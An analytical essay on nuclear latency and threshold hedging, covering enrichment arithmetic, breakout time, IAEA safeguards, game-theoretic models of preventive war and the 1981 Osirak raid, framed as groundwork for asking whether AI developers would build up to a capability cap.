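# How states keep nuclear programmes just below the point that triggers intervention, and whether AI developers would do the same

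## What nuclear latency is and how it is policed

Nuclear latency is a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever its intentions. Any state with a large civil nuclear industry has some, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Some states have practised nuclear hedging, which means building up that capacity on purpose but stopping short of a weapon. One reason to stop is fear of an enforcer, meaning a state, coalition or authority able and willing to punish or halt a programme that goes too far. The trigger is the act or level of capability at which the enforcer actually steps in. Threshold hedging means choosing a level of capability because it is just below the expected trigger. If AI development were capped, as some propose, AI developers might likewise build right up to the cap and wait there.

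### Enriched uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice the material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to manufacture either one.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain one by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the two isotopes only a little, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 5 percent, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent.

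Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A state must then extract it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an explainer from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), shows why by counting atoms. In natural uranium, 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves 7 in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20 percent. Removing only 27 more brings the share to roughly 90 percent. The work is split a little less unevenly than these atom counts. About 70 percent of it gets a state to 5 percent enrichment, another 20 percent gets it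 to 20 percent, and the last tenth gets it to weapons grade.

Holdren reaches much the same answer in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes 202 SWU from natural uranium. Starting from 5 percent reactor fuel takes 58 SWU, so 71 percent of the work is already done. Starting from 60 percent takes 5.3 SWU, so 97 percent is done. A stock of 60 percent uranium is therefore much closer to weapons material than the two-thirds its enrichment level suggests. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that fuel one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year.

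### Significant quantity and breakout time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses the term "significant quantity" for the amount of material that is enough for one weapon. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent uranium-235 or more).

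Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are planning figures for inspections, although people often call them the minimum for a bomb. Moore adds that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA has a practical reason to keep its own figure. Inspectors must visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money.

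Breakout time is the time from a decision to go ahead to having one significant quantity of weapons-grade material. For enriched uranium the basic calculation is a division:

breakout time = (kilograms needed × SWU per kilogram) ÷ SWU the plant delivers per year

Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a US think tank, worked an example using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. A plant delivering 6,000 SWU a year and starting from 19.75 percent uranium needs 17.7 SWU for each kilogram at 90 percent. It could make about 338 kg a year, containing some 305 kg of uranium-235. That is 12 significant quantities, or one a month. The same division, applied to other starting materials, shows how much depends on the stockpile:

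| Starting material | SWU per kg of weapons-grade uranium | Time to one significant quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium | 170 | about 9½ months |
| 3.67 percent | 63 | about 3½ months |
| 19.75 percent | 18 | about 1 month |
| 60 percent | 5 | about 9 days |

The 5 SWU figure comes from Holdren, whose assumptions differ slightly from Henderson's, but the pattern doesn't depend on the difference. The centrifuges are identical in every row. A state can cut its breakout time from most of a year to just over a week without adding centrifuges if it keeps a large enough stock of partly enriched uranium.

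Real estimates are rougher than the figures in the table. Henderson's example assumes that every centrifuge performs perfectly. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) points out that analysts also have to guess how fast a state could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break and how much material would be wasted. Published estimates for Iran in June 2020 ranged from three to six months.

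### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Writers on proliferation use "latency", "hedging" and "threshold" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) treats latency as a spectrum of capability, from a country with a uranium mine and a research reactor to one with large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles. Latency doesn't imply that a country wants the bomb. Hedging means that it also wants the bomb, or at least the option of building one. Brewer calls this "latency with intent", a phrase borrowed from the scholars Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran.

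The political scientist Vipin Narang uses a narrower category, the hard hedger, for a state that tries to become a threshold state with many pieces of a working weapons programme in place. Brewer lists the signs as an ability to produce weapons-grade material, theoretical work on weapons, work on delivery vehicles, and a mainstream domestic debate about whether to build the bomb. The debate matters because a hard hedger has not yet made the political decision to build one.

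Levite and Dalton (2026) give the fullest account of the threshold in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. They count a state as being at the threshold once it could produce a first nuclear device some three to six months after deciding to build one. On their scale, a hedging state is more than six months away from a device and a merely latent one more than two years. A state that has already made the fissile cores and the other components has passed the threshold, even if the parts are stored unassembled in separate buildings. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s, hours or days from a bomb.

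Levite and Dalton list five attributes that a state must develop to reach the threshold, though it need not develop them all at the same pace:

- fissile material
- weaponization and system integration, meaning the people, knowledge and facilities to build a warhead around the core
- delivery vehicles
- militarization, meaning the command, training and procedures that armed forces need to handle such a weapon
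- a policy and strategy for holding the option open and getting something out of it

They also require intent. They use "latency" for capability that a country accumulates by accident, with no plan for a weapon, and "threshold" for a status that a state pursues. Brewer uses "threshold" as shorthand for a high level of capability and notes that the term has no settled definition. Japan's classification depends on which definition is used. It has had plutonium reprocessing since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans for one. Japan is therefore a threshold state by capability alone, but may be only a very capable latent one if intent is required. Capability is the more workable test, since outsiders can estimate a stockpile much more easily than a motive, but it doesn't separate states that others want to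 bomb from states that nobody does.

### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets the legal limit. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and not to seek help in making them. Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article X lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

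The treaty does not define "manufacture", nor does it ban highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or stockpiles of either. Enriching beyond 20 percent and casting uranium into metal have few civilian uses, but Levite and Dalton point out that neither is illegal in itself. They say the negotiators knew this and accepted the gap as one of the concessions needed to get governments to sign, because many would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building it in an emergency. The treaty also requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, which is the short end of Levite and Dalton's threshold range. A state at the threshold could therefore announce its withdrawal, wait out the notice lawfully, and be close to a device when it expired.

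Article III obliges these states to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Under a comprehensive agreement a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. They look for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Inspectors began searching seriously for undeclared sites only after hidden material and activities were discovered in the early 1990s. These discoveries led in 1997 to a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it.

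Inspections cover some states less fully than others. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the IAEA inspects only specified items there. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty voluntarily offer facilities for inspection. A state under comprehensive safeguards may also withdraw material from inspection for non-weapon military use, such as submarine fuel, once it has made an arrangement with the agency.

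The IAEA's routine authority covers nuclear material and the activities around it. The agency has no standing authority to investigate warhead work, missiles or military preparations unless the UN Security Council grants it in a particular case. No international inspector therefore regularly checks three of Levite and Dalton's five attributes, or the strategy behind them. The agency also depends on access that a government can refuse or a war can interrupt, as when it withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Levite and Dalton add that a threshold state can use the agency to certify its progress, since each inspection report confirms that the growing stockpile exists and that the state has declared it properly.

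### Why material gets measured, and what that misses

Enforcers concentrate on material because it is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain, its production needs conspicuous plants, and it can be measured in kilograms. Negotiators also favour measures based on material. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service, for *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), that breakout was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Small teams can design a warhead in ordinary-looking buildings. The Arms Control Association says that the steps after enrichment are easier to hide and that progress in them is harder to measure.

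IAEA inspectors cannot routinely see weapon work, so the agency plans as though it were complete. It estimates that a state would need one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium into finished metal components, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These estimates assume that the conversion plants exist and that every non-nuclear part of the device is already built and tested.

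Breakout time includes no such allowance, and it can overstate or understate how close a state is to a weapon. A state can produce material and design a weapon in parallel, so the time to a device depends roughly on whichever takes longer. When the Iran deal was concluded, US estimates were that each would take about a year. By the spring of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, US officials estimated that Iran could produce the material in as little as one week but would still need about a year for the weapon work. On those estimates, the widely quoted breakout time had fallen about fiftyfold, while the time to a usable device had hardly changed.

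The opposite error is worse for an enforcer. A state could quietly finish its weapon work while keeping its uranium stock steady, and so come much closer to a bomb without changing its breakout time. This is displacement, in which progress shifts to activities the enforcer doesn't measure. Breakout estimates can also leave out secret plants. The one-year figure under the 2015 deal assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use a covert site.

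### What an enforcer can do

The IAEA can do little more than report to its Board of Governors, so punishment is up to states. The mildest measure is refusing to sell. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common rules on exporting reactors, enrichment equipment and dual-use goods. The next steps are censure by the IAEA Board and then sanctions, from a single government or from the UN. An ally can also threaten to withdraw military protection, or offer firmer protection as a reward for stopping.

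Beyond that, the measures become covert. Henderson writes that foreign sabotage "repeatedly plagued" Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. The most extreme measure is a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a state from gaining a capability it does not yet have. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026), one stated aim of the US and Israeli operations that began on 28 February 2026 was to prevent Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon.

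Analysts disagree about how much force can achieve. The Arms Control Association argued in 2026 that strikes cannot destroy what a country has learned about weaponization. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, said in the Miami Herald (2026) that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He argued that killing experienced people makes it less certain that a bomb would work as intended. Both could be right, since a design can survive on paper after the people who could build it are dead.

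Governments have mostly been slow to use force. Levite and Dalton find that policymakers tend to put off the decision, and to reject military action against a state that is approaching the threshold while keeping it in reserve for one that tries to cross. Their main worry is that a successful attack would only delay the programme and might convince the target to build the weapon after all. A hedging state that expects its enemies to reason this way can stop before it crosses the threshold, provided it can tell where they think crossing begins.

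## How a threat of attack can hold a programme below a limit

Stopping below the limit makes sense only if the enforcer would attack a programme that crossed it, which isn't obvious. War harms both sides, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting, such as a freeze in return for concessions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. One of his answers, the commitment problem, underlies most later theory about preventive strikes.

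### Why attack a weapon that does not exist yet

A state that is weak now will be stronger once it has the bomb. Its enemy might live with that if the state promised not to use its new strength to demand more. But nobody can hold the state to that promise once it is armed, so the enemy may prefer to fight while it still has the upper hand, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) quotes Fearon's explanation that the declining state, here the enemy, "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

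Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big the change has to be. Suppose the bomb would raise the state's chance of winning a war by Δ, and war would destroy a fraction d of whatever is at stake. If both sides care enough about the future, the enemy does better to fight now when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to a state about to build superintelligent AI.

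Powell's analysis also suggests at what point in a programme an enforcer will intervene. He discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory and each concession makes the winner a little stronger. As long as power changes smoothly, they never fight, because no single concession is worth a war. Fighting can break out where power jumps, for example because the next piece of territory contains a mountain pass. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the stakes, the jump must be at least d ÷ (1 − d) to make war certain. A nuclear programme looks similar, because a few more centrifuges change the balance of power far less than a working weapon does. An enforcer therefore has reason to tolerate many small advances and act just before the big one.

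Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the shift is probable and lasting as well as large. In 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, and he knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb. He did nothing to stop it, and the Soviets tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe attribute his inaction partly to an American belief that the Soviets would need much longer.

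### What the enforcer can see

In Powell's basic case, power shifts whatever anyone does, as it might through economic growth. But a state chooses whether to start a weapons programme, and a threat can influence that choice. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that if the enforcer can see arming as it happens, and would rather fight than face the finished weapon, it will attack any state that starts. The state would pay for a programme and get a war, so it doesn't start, and the enforcer doesn't have to attack.

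The threat of attack no longer reliably holds a programme below the limit when a state can arm in secret. If the enforcer never attacked without proof, states would benefit from arming secretly. If states always did so, the enforcer would attack on suspicion, and they would then gain nothing from secrecy. In models of this kind, as Bas and Coe describe them, the state therefore arms some of the time and the enforcer attacks some of the time, so some attacks hit states that weren't arming. Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares arming with and without inspections and finds that keeping an enemy uncertain has good results only under limited conditions. Under others, it leads to arming and conflict.

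A state that stops below a limit therefore gains much less from stopping if the enforcer can't see that it has stopped.

### When the enforcer waits and when it strikes

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models an enforcer that watches a weapons programme over time. To get a weapon, a state must complete two stages, which can be thought of as making the material and then building the device. Each attempt may fail. The enforcer sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached and sometimes learns nothing, and in every period it can attack or go on bargaining.

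Once the enforcer knows that the state has cleared the first hurdle, and no deal is available, it attacks if

[δλ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (p − pₙ − c₁ − c₂) > 1 − p + c₁

Here p is the enforcer's chance of winning a war now, and pₙ is its chance once the state is armed. The costs of war per period are c₁ for the enforcer and c₂ for the state. The chance that the state finishes in a given period is λ, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period relative to this one. The left side is what the enforcer expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is what it gives up by fighting now. Suppose a period is a year, the bomb would cut the enforcer's chance of winning from 90 to 60 percent, war would cost each side 3 percent of the stakes a year, and δ is 0.9. The enforcer then attacks if the state's chance of finishing within the year is above about 6 percent. The chance may well be lower than that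 for a programme with both hurdles ahead of it, but may not be for one with a single hurdle left, so the enforcer in the model tolerates early work and attacks late.

A lack of news can also lead to an attack. Bas and Coe calculate how suspicious the enforcer should become as time passes without intelligence. If the state has a 30 percent chance a year of clearing the first hurdle and a 10 percent chance of clearing the second, then after one year without intelligence the enforcer should think it 28 percent likely that the state has cleared the first. The estimate rises to 77 percent after five years and 94 percent after ten. The enforcer can't take reassurance from the absence of a bomb, because the second hurdle is so hard to clear. If the chance of clearing the second is 50 percent a year instead, the estimate never gets above 43 percent, since a state that had cleared the first would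 probably have a bomb by now. An enforcer acting on such an estimate can start a war and then discover that the state had not cleared even the first hurdle. Intelligence that the state is still at the first stage resets the estimate to zero, so a state that wants to stay below the trigger has its own reason to let inspectors in.

However, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* finds that policies meant to slow programmes or monitor them more closely may encourage proliferation. For example, an enforcer that expects better information can wait too long for it, and the state finishes its programme in the meantime.

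The model doesn't let the state go halfway to a bomb and stop, an option that matters here. The state either works on the bomb or doesn't, and without a deal it always works on it.

### How far a state builds

Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, lets the state choose how far to build, and this makes the paper the closest formal treatment of threshold hedging. The enforcer can accept the programme, go to war, or do what Schram calls hassling, which means cutting the programme back with limited operations such as cyberattacks or a single air strike. Building is free in the basic model, so the state wants as much capability as it can get without a war. If it knows the enforcer well, it builds to the exact level at which the enforcer is indifferent between war and hassling:

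level = ω₁ + ω₂ + F ÷ 4

The first two terms are the losses each side would suffer in a war, and F measures how easily the enforcer can hassle. The greater the losses from a war, the further the state can take its programme. Better sabotage also raises the level, because an enforcer that can easily cut back a programme has less need to go to war.

In practice the state doesn't know F, since an enforcer keeps some of its abilities secret. It can rule out war by building only as far as the least capable enforcer would tolerate. Or it can build as far as the most capable one would tolerate and gamble that this is the one it faces. The gamble is worthwhile when the state thinks it is likely enough to be facing a capable enforcer, and when the extra capability is large compared with the losses from a war. Schram reads Iraq's behaviour before 2003 as such a gamble. The United States had responded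 to Iraqi obstruction of inspectors in 1998 with four days of bombing, so Saddam Hussein could expect a similar response, but in 2003 the United States invaded.

Even the cautious state in this model gets hassled. Staying below the trigger for war buys safety from war and from nothing else.

*Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) models a similar restraint among allies, who limit the size or speed of their build-up to avoid provoking a shared enemy. The paper also finds that preventive war should be rare, because the conditions that make it most attractive also make it unlikely.

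Bargaining is one reason a state might want to be close to the limit even if it never means to cross it. In a later article on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that governments are most likely to strike them early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early offer and keep building. Capability short of a bomb is therefore useful even to a state that would willingly give it up in a deal.

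### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published model. A state chooses a level of capability between 0 and 1. Each unit of capability adds 10 to its payoff, so if nobody would stop it, the state would choose 1 and get 10. An enforcer attacks any programme that it measures above 0.6, and an attack reduces the state's payoff by 8. The measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

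At 0.5 the state is safe, because even the worst error gives a reading of only 0.6, and its payoff is 5. At 0.6 half of all readings exceed the trigger, so it gets 6 minus an expected loss of 4, which is 2. At 0.7 an attack is certain and the payoff is −1. At 1 the payoff is 10 − 8 = 2. The state therefore does best at 0.5, staying 0.1 below the trigger to allow for measurement error.

Worse measurement changes the answer:

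| Largest error | Best level for the state | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | anywhere from 0.2 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 |

As the enforcer's measurement error grows, the state stays further below the limit, but once the error exceeds 0.4 the state no longer holds back at all. With an error of 0.5, the only completely safe level is 0.1, which is worth 1 to the state, while a state that completes its programme escapes attack one time in ten. Uncertainty about where the trigger is has exactly the same effect as measurement error.

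Suppose errors are again 0.1, but the enforcer may also attack a programme that is below the trigger, because of faulty intelligence or because it wants a war for other reasons. If the chance of this is q, stopping at 0.5 is worth 5 − 8q, while going all the way is still worth 2. Going all the way is therefore the better choice once q exceeds 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent. The enforcer could make up for this with a heavier attack, but it would have to be much heavier. When q is zero, the state's loss from an attack has to exceed 5 to make stopping worthwhile. When q is one half, the loss has to exceed 10, the whole value of the finished programme.

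The example leaves out the possibility that the state finishes a weapon before the enforcer reacts. This makes crossing the limit more attractive, because a finished weapon may deter the attack. If the state has more than a 37.5 percent chance of finishing in time, and is safe afterwards, finishing the weapon is worth more than the 5 it gets by stopping. This is why breakout time matters to both sides.

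### When states should cluster

Clustering means that more states sit just below a limit than would if the limit didn't exist. The models and the example suggest that clustering requires five conditions.

The state has to know roughly where the trigger is. Altman and Miller point out that enforcers can draw the line in many places, including at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. A declared limit, meaning a trigger the enforcer has announced, helps only if the state believes it.

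The enforcer must also be able to measure what it limits. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that the United States and its allies prefer tangible indicators when they set limits, and that this confounds their policy. A state can easily stop just short of a tangible limit, but it may also be tempted to shift its effort to activities the limit doesn't cover.

Crossing has to cost more than it gains. In the example that means an attack costing more than 5.

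A state will stop just below the limit only if getting close to a weapon is worth something to it. If capability were worth nothing until the weapon was finished, the state would gain nothing by stopping at 0.5 and would finish the weapon to get 2. A state that wants only reactor fuel, and has all it needs at 0.2, will stay at 0.2 whatever the limit is.

Finally, a state that stops below the limit has to be reasonably safe from attack, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. In Benson and Wen (2011), *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, even a government that gets no benefit from the bomb in peacetime builds one if it expects an attack, since weapons would help it in the war. The enforcer then attacks because it thinks the state is probably armed. A good number of the targeted programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*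 were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Sobek, Foster and Robison also find, across many countries, that rivals have reason to use force while a programme is still unfinished.

Where one of these conditions fails, the state should do something else:

| Pattern | When to expect it | What a case would look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | All five conditions hold | The state advances to just under the limit and stays there |
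| Wide margin | The trigger is vague or measurement is poor, and crossing is very costly | The state stops well short, or gives up sensitive work altogether |
| Displacement | The enforcer measures one part of the programme and not the others | The measured part stands still while secret sites, warhead design or missiles move ahead |
| Dash for the weapon | The penalty is weak, the state can finish quickly, or it expects an attack anyway | The state speeds up and crosses |

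A single programme can show more than one of these patterns, such as clustering in its uranium stock and displacement into warhead work. A wide margin is hard to tell from a lack of interest in the bomb, since either would keep the programme small. The most useful cases are those in which the limit or the penalty changed, because a state held back by the threat should then have adjusted its programme.

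## The reactors bombed in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981, Israel's air force bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi research reactor, and changed the penalty that a hedging state could expect. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) describes this as the first successful raid on an enemy's reactor. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007. Neither Iraq nor Syria had crossed a limit that Israel had announced. Iraq had declared its reactor to inspectors, while Syria had hidden its own, so the raids also bear on whether a hedging state is safer in the open or in secret.

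### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Iraq got its first reactor from the Soviet Union in 1968 and signed the NPT a year later. Around the end of 1974 it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, that reactor could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a small research reactor and a larger, 70-megawatt one of a type called Osiris. The larger reactor was called Osirak, a combination of Osiris and Iraq.

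Osirak's fuel was a proliferation risk in itself, because it was uranium enriched to 93 percent. France delivered about 12 kg of it in 1980, containing about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity. France had been developing a substitute called Caramel, eventually enriched to only 7 percent, too low for a bomb. Iraq turned it down, and France kept to the original contract, largely because Caramel was not yet on the market.

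France also took secret precautions, which it described to American officials, according to a National Security Archive briefing reprinted in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). One was to irradiate the fuel before delivery, which would have made it harder to turn into a weapon. The archive's researchers could not tell whether anyone had informed Israel. If nobody had, Israel was judging the reactor without knowing about some of the precautions.

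The reactor could also have made plutonium, though experts disagreed about how much. Reiter collects the estimates, and dividing them into the IAEA's 8 kg gives the time to one significant quantity:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 1 year |

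These figures assume that nobody would have noticed or intervened. The CIA thought Iraq could raise output to 10 kg a year by modifying the reactor, but doubted it could do so without the inspectors or the French finding out. The Congressional Research Service estimated shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead.

Iraq would have found it hard to make plutonium unobserved. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France controlled the fuel. But the IAEA and Iraq had not yet settled the detailed inspection plan, including cameras, and in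 late 1980 Iraq kept inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid. Some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### What Iraq had and had not decided

Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying the reactors was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs and Options*, a memorandum from about 1979, American intelligence analysts found no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons. But they believed it had decided to put itself in a position to do so, which is nuclear hedging.

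The analysts also considered how Iraq would avoid provoking an attack, and listed possible Israeli pre-emption among the constraints on it. They expected Iraq to prefer slow, covert research to a conspicuous shortcut such as seizing the French fuel, which they thought it would try only as a last resort. They wrote that if Iraq could avoid alarming Israel and the West for four or five years, it might depend less on foreign suppliers, and Israel might find an attack harder to carry out and to justify. Israel bombed the reactor about two years later, in 1981.

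Iraqi scientists have since given conflicting accounts of when the weapons effort began. Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam directly ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. But Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar". David Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, also came to think Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Two of Hamza's former colleagues, Imad Khadduri and Jafar Dhia Jafar, say the effort began only after the raid. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005) quotes Jafar's version.

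The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who reconstructed the history from new Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli attack triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". The article describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq intended to use Osirak to train its scientists in skills they would need if Iraq ever got a more suitable, uninspected reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons.

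This evidence does not show that the reactor was meant only for peaceful use. In 1981, Iraq appears to have wanted the option of a bomb and to have said so publicly, but to have had no settled plan for getting one.

### Why Israel struck in June 1981

Israel tried other methods first. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment in France, and in 1980 it assassinated a leading scientist in the programme. It also asked France to end its help. Iran bombed the site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but hit only secondary buildings.

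The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), issued two days after the raid, gives the official reasons. Israel believed that Iraq had designed the reactor to produce bombs for use against Israel. Its intelligence sources said the reactor would start up at the beginning of either July or September 1981. Israel argued that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, and that no Israeli government could have considered doing so. Israel therefore thought it had between one and three months left to act.

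The models in the previous section assume that an attack would do the enforcer the same harm whenever it happened, which gives the enforcer a reason to wait until the programme is close to success. At Osirak, the harm to Israel from attacking was about to increase sharply, so the reactor's start-up date was more urgent than the date of a possible bomb. The bomb was at least a year further off even on Israel's own estimate of plutonium output, and probably many more.

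Israel had come close to telling the United States in private that the reactor's start-up was the trigger, but it had not announced this. After meeting Prime Minister Menachem Begin in July 1980, the US ambassador, Samuel Lewis, warned Washington to expect unilateral action within about six months. In a cable sent two days after the raid, quoted in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, he recalled that the talks had left him with "no doubt" that Israel would destroy the reactor before it became operational. Lewis's warnings were lost or ignored when Ronald Reagan's administration took over in January 1981, and the raid surprised it completely. Iraq knew from the sabotage and the assassination that Israel objected to the reactor, but it had much less evidence of when Israel would resort to bombing.

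Begin may also have had domestic reasons for the timing. He faced an election three weeks later, which his party won, and the National Security Archive notes that many people believed he chose the date partly to impress voters. Slowing its programme can't protect a target from motives like these.

Eight American-built F-16s bombed the reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, although Israel claimed in its statement that no foreign expert was hurt.

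Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It noted that Israel had not joined the NPT, called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and declared Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and held back some F-16s, then resumed deliveries within months. According to the Wilson Center, Secretary of State Alexander Haig's policy was to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". The American delegation walked out of the IAEA in protest when members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, and stayed away until the following February.

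Israel announced its general policy only after the 1981 raid, when Begin promised that it would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against Israel. This policy is now known as the Begin doctrine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) reports that many people drew parallels with Begin when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025.

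### How Iraq's programme changed after the raid

Before June 1981, Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget for building a bomb, according to Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*. By September it had a secret programme with its own funding. That month Saddam brought back Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Jafar recalls Saddam telling him that Iraq could not "keep the Israelis' aggression at bay without something to deter them" and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret.

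Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These rough figures come from Hamza and Jafar, and the later ones presumably reflect years of growth, which the raid may have started but didn't wholly cause. The figure of 400 scientists also seems to conflict with Braut-Hegghammer's finding that no weapons staff existed before the raid, unless those scientists were working on nuclear research in general.

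Iraq also changed its method, from relying on a foreign reactor to enriching uranium, and tried several techniques at once in case some failed. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the CIA's later investigation of Iraqi weapons, which attributes this turn to secret enrichment both to the bombing and to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. Iraq had wanted to rebuild, and Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay, but the war with Iran kept European engineers away and France would now supply only Caramel fuel.

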